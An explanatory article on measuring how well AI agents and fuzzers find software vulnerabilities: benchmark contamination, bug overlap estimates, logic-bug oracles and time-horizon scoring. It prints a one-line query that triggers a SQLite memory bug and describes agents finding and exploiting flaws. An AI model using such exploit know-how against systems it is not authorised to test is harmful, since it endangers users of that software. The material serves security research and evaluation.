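Benchmark designers have tried several ways to deal with models looking up or remembering known bugs. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues delete the project's history and cut off network access, which stops an agent from looking up the answer but can't remove what the model learned in training. A benchmark made only of recent bugs works until the next generation of models, which may have seen those bugs in training. Anthropic ran a test on 21 bugs and also checked what the model remembered.

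Private tasks stay useful as tests for longer because models are less likely to have trained on them. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results on 100 unpublished web application exercises, which agents attempt without source code. Claude Opus 5 solved the most, with 22. But outsiders can't inspect the exercises, and the company also sells similar ones for training AI models, so readers have to trust it to keep the two sets apart.

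SWE-Test makes memorization less useful by choosing targets that nobody has written about. A model's training data may include a program's source code, but it is unlikely to include an input labelled as the one that takes a particular branch in a particular build. This is probably the most durable remedy, because researchers can produce new targets by running a fuzzer on a newer version. However, the tasks are less closely related to finding vulnerabilities.

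### Bugs missing from the list

Nobody knows how many real bugs a large program contains, so benchmarks measure recall against the bugs on their list. An agent gets no credit for finding a bug that isn't on the list, even a more serious one.

In CyberGym, the agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version of a program, and each counted as a failure. When Wang and colleagues ran these inputs on the latest versions, 35 still caused crashes, which they traced to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Other crashes revealed 18 cases in which the developers' patch had not completely fixed the original bug.

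FuzzingBrain-Bench solves this problem by accepting any crash, but it then has no known total of bugs from which to calculate recall. Planted bugs provide that total but are somewhat less realistic. Systems can also find bugs that were not planted. In DARPA's final, they found 18 real vulnerabilities. The most informative report gives the share of planted bugs found and the number of confirmed new bugs separately, because their sum would have no clear meaning.

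SWE-Test's fixed tasks concern code branches, so all the correct answers are known. Online Arena scores coverage for the same reason and reports bugs separately. But as with fuzzers, an agent that covers more code does not always find more bugs. Kimi-K2.6 had slightly higher coverage than GLM-5.2 but found four bugs to GLM's five.

### When the tasks run out

A benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach 100 per cent. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that the difference between 90 and 95 per cent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills. With CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the standard error of a 90 per cent score is about 0.8 percentage points. A five-point lead is therefore probably not due to chance, but it may not carry over to other tasks.

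The unsolved tasks may also be atypical. TrendAI reports that the 3 per cent AESIR has not solved come mostly from a few projects that demand extremely precise file formats, such as certain FFmpeg decoders and smartcard software. A system could gain a percentage point or two by learning those formats without improving on other software.

One response is to make the task longer. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects to test the whole sequence of finding a bug, proving it with an input and writing a patch. Another is to choose harder programs. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests bug hunting in browser engines, and the best single system solved 32 per cent of the tasks for V8 and 38.8 per cent of those for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent. Two agents together solved 37.9 per cent of the V8 tasks and 48.8 per cent of the SpiderMonkey tasks, more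 than either did alone, so a single agent's score understates what a user with both could find.

Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, from the AI security company Irregular. It gives an agent a goal and a real phone, database or network with its normal defences, with no list of bugs to exhaust. Irregular also gives credit for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone and has the agent work in the browser, which should not be able to see the other apps. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably broken through one of the browser's restrictions.

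The difficulty of such a task is hard to know in advance. Irregular estimates it from factors such as the amount of code the agent can see, how many people have already examined the system and how many steps an attack would need, then compares the estimate with the results. A target can become easier if somebody publishes a bug in it, and scores from different versions may not be comparable. Irregular therefore records the exact version and date of every evaluation.

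### What the fuzzer does in each benchmark

Much of the material in these benchmarks comes from fuzzers, but none of the published designs compares a fuzzer with the agents under the same conditions.

| Benchmark | Role of the fuzzer |
|---|---|
| CyberGym | found every bug |
| FuzzingBrain-Bench | supplies the harnesses and some of the bugs |
| AI Cyber Challenge | forms part of the contestants' systems |
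| SWE-Test, fixed branches | reached every target |
| SWE-Test, Online Arena | sets the starting point with 72 hours of inputs |

Online Arena comes closest to a contest between AI and a fuzzer, because it scores only what the fuzzer had not covered. TrendAI's account compares fuzzing with AI on the same tasks, but the fuzzer's seeds came from bugs the company had already reproduced.

FuzzingBrain-Bench lets agents submit inputs to the harness one at a time but doesn't let them run a fuzzer on it, because Sheng, Kezic and colleagues want the score to reflect how well a model understands the code rather than how long it fuzzes. This is sensible for comparing models with one another, but a fuzzer might crash many of the same 60 programs within minutes, and the benchmark can't show whether it would.

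That comparison would take little extra work, because 68 of the 77 harnesses are already built for libFuzzer and the other nine for Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java. A tester could run each harness several times for 30 minutes, with the project's own test files as seeds, and count the crashes by the same signatures. The challenges that only Opus crashed would then be worth a longer rediscovery test, with better harness settings and a much larger budget for the fuzzer.

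## Do AI systems and fuzzers find the same bugs?

Google regularly runs both a fuzzer and an AI system on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, so its records come closer to a direct comparison than any of these benchmarks. Groß (2026) compared the two systems' bug reports from April to September 2026 in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, for Google's Project Zero security team.

### Two tools on the same new code

The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, generates JavaScript programs and runs them in V8. Groß, Koch and colleagues (*FUZZILLI*, 2023) designed it to find vulnerabilities in just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate frequently used JavaScript into machine code while a web page is running. The AI system, BigSleep, is a language model agent that reviews recent changes to V8 and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously, and the first usually pick up a change within a few hours,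 while BigSleep runs once a day. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google service that sorts crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker.

Both tools look for bugs in newly added code, so neither has had much longer than the other to search it. A comparison on old code would favour BigSleep, because developers have already fixed most of the bugs Fuzzilli can easily find there. Fuzzilli is also a strong baseline on V8 because it specialises in JavaScript engines. A general-purpose fuzzer might have done much worse.

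### Which reports count

The lead changes hands with each filter:

| Reports, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

The first row includes all bugs. Many of BigSleep's early reports were about configuration and integration, such as a fault in the mechanism that blocks unsafe settings. Groß considers these reports legitimate but not very important for security, so the second row includes only bugs that the tracker labels as vulnerabilities. This removes 78 per cent of BigSleep's reports and 44 per cent of Fuzzilli's.

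Some of the remaining reports describe behaviour that V8's developers intended, and others are duplicates, which the tracker doesn't always mark. In May, for instance, ClusterFuzz filed a crash from Fuzzilli, assigned it to an engineer, and closed it later that day because the test case no longer crashed V8. No developer had touched the report. It was most likely a duplicate of a bug that developers had just fixed, and ClusterFuzz had failed to match the two because their stack traces differed slightly. Counting every report the tracker lists as fixed would therefore count some bugs twice.

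The last row keeps only what Groß calls actionable vulnerabilities, meaning those that nobody has marked as duplicates or intended behaviour and that at least one fix refers to. This filter removes 79 per cent of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities and 53 per cent of BigSleep's. Groß describes the result, 45 to 37, as roughly a tie. If each of the 82 reports were equally likely to come from either tool, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than 40 per cent of the time.

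### How many bugs both tools found

Tools that find the same number of bugs could have found the same bugs or entirely different ones. Groß used the bug tracker to estimate an overlap of 25 per cent, but he warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap.

One likely reason is timing. If Fuzzilli finds a bug within hours and a developer fixes it that afternoon, the tracker may list it only under Fuzzilli, even though BigSleep might have found it the next morning. Unnoticed duplicates also hide overlap, because a bug that both tools found is counted as two.

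Project Zero therefore ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to test how far the two tools could overlap in theory, and found an overlap of roughly 60 per cent. This figure covers bugs that both tools could find, while the 25 per cent covers only bugs that both did report during six months of normal operation. The 60 per cent may be somewhat too high, because a recent model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the older bugs.

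Groß concludes that, whichever figure is right, a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches, and he recommends using both. For bugs that either tool can find, the choice depends on cost and speed. The rest may show that one tool can find bugs the other can't, and in some cases that tool is the fuzzer.

The 25 per cent overlap alone would not show that the tools have different strengths, because a low overlap can also come from luck. Suppose Google ran two identical copies of one tool, and each independently had a 40 per cent chance of finding any given bug. Out of 100 bugs, each copy would find 40 on average, including 16 that the other also found. Together they would find 64 bugs, so the overlap would be 16 out of 64, or 25 per cent. The dedicated experiments are better evidence, provided that each tool had enough tries at each bug for luck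 to matter little.

The types of bug involved help explain why AI systems and fuzzers would miss different ones. The configuration problems that BigSleep reported often cause no behaviour that a fuzzer would detect. Concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact order in which parallel parts of a program run, are also hard to find by fuzzing. In a 2023 talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith explained that a program capable of triggering such a bug may run many times without the right timing. Fuzzilli specialises in JIT compilers, but fuzzers can miss subtle mistakes there too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists an incorrect equality check in Firefox's JIT compiler, found with AI in code that researchers inside and outside the company had fuzzed extensively.

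Fuzzers have the advantage on bugs that need an odd combination of ordinary-looking values, as the CyberGym results for long inputs suggested.

### Estimating what both tools missed

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many bugs are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake.

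For bugs, write *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number that each tool found, *m* for the number that both found, and *N* for the unknown total. If the tools work independently, the first tool should find the same share of the second tool's bugs as of all bugs:

```
m / n2 = n1 / N,   so   N = n1 × n2 / m
```

Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep found 45. Suppose the 25 per cent overlap means that both tools found a quarter of all the vulnerabilities found by either. If *m* is the number that both found, the tools found 82 − *m* different vulnerabilities in total, and solving *m* ÷ (82 − *m*) = 0.25 gives an *m* of about 16. The estimated total, including vulnerabilities that neither tool found, is 37 × 45 ÷ 16, or about 104. The tools would have found 66 of these and missed about 38.

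That is the usual way to express the overlap of two lists, but the estimate depends heavily on it. If the 25 per cent were a share of Fuzzilli's 37 bugs, *m* would be about 9 and *N* about 185. The estimate also depends on how duplicates are treated. When both tools report a bug and a developer marks the second report as a duplicate, the bug drops out of one tool's count. In the extreme case, every shared bug would be counted for only one tool, so the 37 and the 45 would add up to 82 different bugs. Both tools would have found about 20 of these, and restoring the missing reports would put *N* between 120 and 130.

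Even with the first reading, chance makes the estimate uncertain. With 16 shared bugs, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 75 to 130, assuming the tools find bugs independently.

In practice they rarely are. Suppose three programs have 100 bugs each, and two tools each find an average of 35 bugs per program. In the first program, every bug is equally hard to find. In the second, each tool has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of 50 easy bugs and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. In the third, the chances are the same, but the bugs that are easy for one tool are hard for the other.

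| Program | Both tools find | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs equally hard | 12.25 | 100 | 100 |
| Same bugs easy for both | 18.5 | 66 | 100 |
| Each tool has its own easy bugs | 6 | 204 | 100 |

Writing *p* and *q* for the average chance that each tool finds a bug, the estimate is roughly

```
N × p × q / (p × q + c)
```

where *c* is the covariance of the two chances. It is positive if the same bugs tend to be easy for both tools, which makes the estimate too low, and negative if they tend to be easy for different tools, which makes it too high.

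Both kinds of error probably affect the V8 figures. Bugs that any tool can find easily, such as those in a new feature that crashes at the slightest misuse, push the estimate down. Bugs that only one of the tools is good at finding push it up. Quick fixes also push it up, because they remove bugs before the second tool can find them. Nobody can tell from the two lists which effect is larger.

If 60 per cent of the bugs found had been shared, *m* would be about 31 and *N* about 54, so the tools would have missed only about three. The estimate therefore depends heavily on *m*, which is the hardest number to establish from a bug tracker. The 60 per cent comes from different bugs and a different kind of test, so 54 isn't a serious alternative estimate.

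Capture-recapture also leaves out bugs that neither tool could find. For V8, those would include flaws that no test case can reveal to ClusterFuzz. The total of 104 is therefore an estimate of how many bugs these two tools could find in six months of new code, with the checks they had.

### Finding the SQLite bug again

In a rediscovery test, the tester goes back to the faulty version of the code, so quick fixes are not a problem. Google tried this in 2024 after BigSleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

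BigSleep had some help with the original discovery, as SecurityWeek reports that the researchers asked it to review recent changes to SQLite and look for something similar to a recently patched vulnerability. The agent found what Google describes as an exploitable stack buffer underflow, an error in which a program accesses memory before the start of a temporary array. SQLite had not yet officially released the faulty code. According to Project Zero (2024), both OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own testing had missed the flaw.

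A single short query triggers it:

```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The function `generate_series` supplies the numbers from 1 to 10 as if they were rows in a table. `ROWID` is a row number that SQLite provides automatically and refers to internally as column −1. The code that plans this query expects a column number between 0 and 2. In a test build, an assertion (a check that stops the program when a condition is false) catches the −1. Without the assertion, the program uses it as a position in an array.

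The researchers then fuzzed SQLite for 150 CPU-hours without finding the bug. According to SC Media, the BigSleep team attributed the miss to the configuration of the available harnesses and to AFL having reached a natural saturation point on SQLite after years of use. BestHub's *How an LLM Discovered a Real‑World SQLite Stack Buffer Overflow*, a summary of the team's work, adds that OSS-Fuzz's setup did not enable `generate_series` and that one of its files contained an older version of the faulty function, without the flaw, so more time on OSS-Fuzz would not have helped. For the 150-CPU-hour test, the researchers ran AFL on the same program that BigSleep had examined and added the necessary keywords to AFL's dictionary. AFL still missed the bug because coverage did not show when it was getting closer.

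AFL therefore had a suitable harness, the right words and an assertion that would stop the program, but it didn't have a large budget. If its chance of success was the same in every hour, 150 CPU-hours without a result imply, at 95 per cent confidence, that AFL would need at least about 50 CPU-hours on average to find the bug. A hundred processor cores can complete 50 CPU-hours in thirty minutes. The test is good evidence that the bug wasn't easy for AFL to find, but it is far from showing that AFL would miss it with a hundred times the budget.

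The choice of fuzzer also matters. AFL changes the text of existing queries, and SQLite rejects most of the results. A fuzzer that builds valid SQL, much as Fuzzilli builds valid JavaScript, might combine a table function with a condition on `ROWID` fairly soon. If it did, the bug would count as one that fuzzing can find, even though AFL missed it.

A test of a single bug that an AI system found also doesn't show which bugs the system missed. To learn whether two methods complement each other, a tester has to try each method on bugs that the other found. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports half of such a test, in which a system that combines agents with the fuzzer Jazzer exploited 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer alone had missed.

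Testing whether an AI system can find the bugs that a fuzzer found requires the same precautions against contamination that benchmark designers take. The agent should review the whole change or module, because pointing it to one function would remove much of the search. It also needs several runs because its results, like a fuzzer's, vary from run to run.

### When nothing crashes

The V8 and SQLite comparisons depend on a failure that a machine can detect. Many vulnerabilities, like the invoice bug in the web shop, don't cause one. Software testers call this the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether a program's output is right.

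Researchers at Palo Alto Networks scanned 3,915 open-source projects with an AI system called NOVA and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) says that only 557 of them, or 4 per cent, involved memory or calculation errors. Traditional fuzzing targets, which also include resource problems and denial of service, made up 8 per cent in total. The other 92 per cent were flaws such as missing permission checks, path traversals and code injections, which normally don't cause a crash.

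The 92 per cent figure depends on the programming languages of the projects chosen, so it can't be read as the share of vulnerabilities that fuzzers miss. NOVA's findings in C and C++ were mostly memory errors, while those in PHP, Java and Python were dominated by broken access control. The company also validated the findings itself and hasn't named any of the projects, so nobody outside can check the figures. Fuzzers can also find some bugs that don't cause a crash. Jazzer, for example, has detectors for several kinds of injection and for path traversal in Java programs.

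Besides using those detectors, another way to give a fuzzer a better oracle is to compare two results that should be the same. Testers do not need to know the right answer in advance, because any difference means that one of the two is wrong. An engineer writing for SemiAnalysis tested part of the LLVM compiler this way, generating random programs and checking that each one behaved the same before and after compilation, and found five bugs in a few weeks. The same method works for JavaScript engines, where a function should return the same answer before and after the JIT compiler translates it.

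Most programs have no second version to compare with, so someone has to write down a rule for correct behavior. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every valid input, and a tool searches for an input that breaks it. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent propose properties based on function names, comments and documentation, then write and run the tests. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the code or the test was at fault before reporting a bug.

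In NumPy, a library for numerical computing, the agent tested a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. Such numbers are always positive, so the agent checked for that and found that some were negative. A rounding problem caused the error, and the researchers fixed it. A fuzzer could easily have produced the same inputs, but it would not have flagged the negative numbers without a rule that the output must be positive.

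A rule that the agent infers may also be wrong. In a date-handling library, the agent found that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. The agent produced 984 reports on more than 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and judged 56 per cent to be valid bugs. They would have reported only 32 per cent to the maintainers. A model then ranked the reports, and 86 per cent of the highest-scoring ones were valid. The bugs were of every kind, and most of them probably had no effect on security.

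An agent and a fuzzer can also work together, with the agent writing rules that the fuzzer tries to break. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, which adds an agent's inferred rules to a program as assertions. One assertion, for example, requires two parts of a program to agree on the number of channels. CODE-AUGUR then steers the fuzzer towards inputs that come closer to breaking the assertion, even where ordinary coverage has stopped growing. On two benchmarks, it found 34 to 370 per cent more bugs than other agent-based systems, including the winner of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. When an assertion fails, someone still has to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong.

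### Twenty-one logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) describes a more direct test of how well models find bugs without a crash to guide them. Anthropic defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules, or invariants, governing how the software should work.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from compression programs (three from zstd and one from Brotli). Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before the patch. In the blind trials it had to work out what rule the code might be breaking, and in the informed trials the researchers told it the rule.

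They tried four methods. In agentic code review, the model read the code and tested possible bugs. In an informal correctness proof, it tried to argue that the code always obeys its rules, because a gap in the argument may reveal a bug. In the third method, the model helped with fuzzing. In the fourth, it directed a symbolic execution engine, which solves for an input instead of guessing one.

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the rule |
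|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading, 2 confirmed by the engine |

Each method had three runs per bug and needed only one success to count as rediscovering it. In each run, the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs, which the researchers scored only after the run ended. An input counted as a rediscovery if the patched and unpatched programs returned different results for it. This comparison solves the oracle problem only for the researchers, because the model never sees the patched version. It also limits the test to bugs that already have a fix. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule, though with 1,000 tries some successes could be luck.

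Code review missed ten bugs in the blind trials but only one in the informed trials, where the model knew the rule. So in most cases the model could build a suitable input once it knew what to look for. The hard part was guessing which of the program's many unwritten rules the code broke.

Fuzzing found none of the bugs, but the fuzzer may well have run inputs on which the two versions differ. Without a crash, nothing distinguishes those inputs from millions of harmless ones, and the model could submit only 1,000. An ordinary fuzzer might have found several of the bugs if it could have compared the program with the patched version. Nobody has a patched version when looking for an unknown bug, so fuzzers have the same disadvantage in practice. Fuzzing found only one bug even when the model was given the rule, which suggests that the missing oracle wasn't the only obstacle. The model also had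 to turn the rule into a check and get the fuzzer to the right part of the program.

This result contrasts with the large gains reported for CODE-AUGUR, which also combines a model's rules with a fuzzer, but the two tests used different bugs. Imperial College London tested CODE-AUGUR on bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge and a public vulnerability database, while Anthropic chose bugs that automatic tools rarely detect. CODE-AUGUR also rewards the fuzzer for getting closer to breaking a rule, and Anthropic's method may have given its fuzzer less guidance.

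All four methods used a language model, so the experiment compares ways of using one. It doesn't include what would be the strongest alternative for finding bugs like these, a fuzzer that an expert had set up with hand-written assertions for SQLite or image-png.

### Did the models remember the bugs?

Anthropic also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on text about the bugs, so Anthropic asked each model about all 21 without showing it the code.

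Help Net Security reports that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none of the bugs. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it falsely recalled bugs the researchers had made up at about the same rate, so those three are weak evidence that it remembered any. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed after that.

Of the 21 bugs, there were nine that no model recognised. In code review, Sonnet 4.5 found none of these, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The improvement therefore holds for bugs the models showed no sign of remembering, though nine bugs is thin evidence.

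Mythos 5.2 did better on the other twelve, finding ten. Memory may have helped, but those bugs may also have been easier. Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21, yet it also did better on the twelve, finding four of them and one of the nine. A model can benefit from having read a patch even if it fails to recall the bug when asked, so the check probably catches only the clearer cases of contamination.

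The runs also found 316 other bugs in the old versions of the four projects, as judged by a language model that checked the findings and removed duplicates. The maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them.

### One shared finding out of 121

Two AI systems may also find different bugs. In November 2026, Echo, a software security company, gave two Java libraries and one JavaScript package to three models: Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. All three had the same instructions, tools and versions of the code.

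*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that three models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeated reports, unreachable code, documented behaviour and false positives, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these appeared in all three models' findings, while 20 appeared in two models' findings and 100 in only one model's.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Echo then ran an automatic proof-of-concept test on 55 of the findings rated High or Critical, and 42 passed. Of those, 25 came from Mythos, nine from GLM and eight from Sol, though different models may have found some of the same bugs. Echo did not test findings with lower ratings. The ratings were also unreliable. For example, GLM rated one flaw Critical, Mythos rated it High, Sol treated it as documented behaviour, and the automatic test rated it Low.

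Some results suggest that the models have different strengths. Sol produced six of the seven validated findings in one Java library, while GLM found six in the other library that the other two models missed. SRLabs, a security consultancy, reached the same conclusion after testing four other models on two programs. It found Claude best at reasoning about overall program design and GLM-5 best at tracing data, and reported that the four together found considerably more than any one of them.

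But each model in Echo's test ran only once, and a single model whose findings vary between runs could produce similar figures in three runs. If the three programs contained 297 potential issues and one model had a 16 per cent chance of reporting each issue in any run, three runs would give, on average, 101 issues that appear once, 19 that appear twice and one that appears in all three. Echo's figures were 100, 20 and 1. Real issues differ in difficulty, so they wouldn't all have the same chance of being reported, but this calculation fits the results without assuming any difference between Mythos, Sol and GLM.

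False alarms also lower the agreement, because models that make mistakes will often make different ones. Thirteen of the 55 serious findings failed Echo's automatic test, and the untested findings may include many more that are wrong. Agreement on the real bugs is therefore probably higher than one in 121.

Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie points out that a defender who relies on one model might never see the vulnerability that an attacker finds with another. An attacker might also find it by running the defender's own model a second time. Echo could separate differences between models from variation between runs by running each model several times on the same library. If two runs of Mythos find the same vulnerabilities much more often than a run of Mythos and a run of Sol do, using a second model has a benefit that rerunning the first does not. If they do so no more often, the defender could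 get the same benefit by running the first model again.

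## How long would an expert take, and how is that turned into a score?

An AI system's score against expert time is usually its time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. METR, a non-profit research organisation, developed the method for software engineering, and other groups have since applied it to security. The human times are the hardest part to get right. They come from timed attempts, contests and estimates, each with its own errors.

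### Stopwatches, contests and estimates

The most direct way to measure how long a human would take is to time an expert on the same task as the AI system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this for more than a third of the tasks in its main set, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An eight-hour task takes a specialist's whole working day and yields only one timing, and another specialist might have needed half or twice as long. AISI has only a few such timings for its longest tasks.

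Some people never finish, so their times are censored, as with a fuzzing run that never triggers the bug. Suppose five experts try a task with an eight-hour limit. Two finish, after five and seven hours, and three run out of time. The successful attempts average six hours, but the median expert needs more than eight. Leaving out the failures therefore makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and the error is probably largest for the hardest ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which both novices and people with technical training found the harder capture-the-flag puzzles very difficult.

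Capture-the-flag contests are a ready source of human solving times because the organisers record when each team submits a solution. Players call the first correct submission "first blood". Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used first-blood times for 40 puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The times ranged from two minutes to about 25 hours.

The fastest team's time is a poor estimate of how long a typical expert would take. If 100 teams solved a puzzle and about two-thirds of them took between half and double the median time, the fastest would need only about a sixth of the median. A four-person team that finishes in two hours may also have put in eight person-hours of work. The recorded time can also be too long, because the clock may run while the team works on another puzzle. A puzzle that no team solves has no first-blood time, so the hardest tasks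 may be left out.

Peters mostly estimated the times for the other 512 of his 552 tasks. He timed himself on some very short command-line tasks and estimated the rest. For most of the longer tasks, he set a few reference times by hand, asked a language model to estimate others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters, a software engineer rather than a security specialist, relied more on the model as the tasks became longer and more complex.

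Peters took his reference times for the contest puzzles from Cybench, so any bias in the first-blood times carried over to his estimates. In a later discussion, he agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

Estimators also usually know the solution. Someone who has just read how a puzzle works may forget how many wrong ideas a solver would try first, so their estimates are probably too low for puzzles that depend on one unexpected insight. Knowing the solution should matter less for routine work, such as writing a script whose steps are clear from the start.

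### From success rates to a horizon

Once every task has a human time, researchers fit a curve to the AI system's successes and failures:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log2 h − log2 t)))
```

Here *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half. The slope *b* determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

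The equation comes from exam design. Peters explains that examiners use similar curves, in what is called item response theory, to predict whether a student of a given ability will solve a question of a given difficulty. METR's contribution was to measure difficulty by how long a human takes. Because the equation uses the logarithm of that time, going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty.

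Take a system with a horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.6:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 36 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 24 hours | 14% |

To find the 80 per cent horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

```
b × log2(h / t) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386
log2(h / t)     = 1.386 / 0.6   = 2.31
t               = 3 hours / 2^2.31 ≈ 36 minutes
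```

The same system can therefore have a horizon of three hours or 36 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. If the slope *b* were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon would rise to about 81 minutes, but the 50 per cent horizon would still be three hours.

AISI reports 80 per cent horizons. Its figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, which would correspond to a 50 per cent horizon of about 80 minutes if the slope were 0.6. Two published horizons are directly comparable only if they use the same threshold.

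A system with a three-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that take an expert less than three hours. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but have little trouble with others that people find hard. The curve averages over one collection of tasks, so the same model could have a different horizon on a different collection.

Chance also affects the results. In Peters's study, OpenAI's small o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He found no fault in the logs and thought noise the most likely explanation, because each model had only one attempt per task and few tasks took longer than about ten minutes.

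### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If every human time in a study is half what it should be, perhaps because the experts were unusually fast, every model's horizon also comes out at half its true value. Halving *t* subtracts 1 from log2 *t*, which shifts the fitted curve left by one unit without changing its shape. The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, stays the same because halving every horizon doesn't change the ratios between them.

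An error that grows with the length of the task does change the doubling time. Fast contest teams could cause one. Four people can't do much to speed up a one-minute task, but they can divide up one that takes days. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks and fall further and further short for longer ones, while the best model's true horizon doubles every six months:

| Months since start | True horizon | With every time halved | With a growing error |
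|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| 24 | 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 48 | 256 minutes | 128 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months |

With the growing error, the recorded time in this example is the true time in minutes raised to the power 0.75, so the horizon seems to double only three times in 24 months instead of four. More generally, if the recorded time is proportional to *t*^*a*, where *t* is the true time, the apparent doubling time is the true doubling time divided by *a*. If people overestimate long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, *a* is greater than 1 and progress looks faster than it is.

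Random errors in the time estimates, with some too long and others too short, also flatten the fitted curve by mixing up tasks that the model finds easy and hard. This can lower the 80 per cent horizon while leaving the 50 per cent horizon about the same. In the three-hour example, if the fitted slope falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon falls from 36 minutes to 26.

Peters found a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, about a tenth of what METR had found for software engineering. His doubling time of about five months was much closer to METR's seven. Underestimating all the human times by the same factor could explain this pattern, because it would shorten the horizons without changing the doubling time. But security tasks may also be harder for models than programming tasks of the same length. Peters suggests that a single wrong step can ruin an attack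 and give the model little information about what went wrong, whereas programming errors are often easier to find and fix.

### Where the tasks become too easy

AISI's tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI fits its curve to results from runs of at most 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether their results mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

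The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check can't reveal an error in the human times, because every model's horizon relies on them.

Only six of AISI's tasks have a human time of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. These results make the horizon almost impossible to calculate, because the fit needs tasks that the model often fails in order to locate *h*. If the model solves every task, a horizon of 50 hours fits the results about as well as one of 500. AISI's error bars for the two models are therefore very wide at the upper end.

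Six tasks are also a small sample of the eight-hour tasks that AISI might have chosen. A model that could solve only 61 per cent of such tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of solving all six in a random sample. Running each task ten more times would show how reliably the model solves those six, but AISI would need new tasks to find out how well it does on others.

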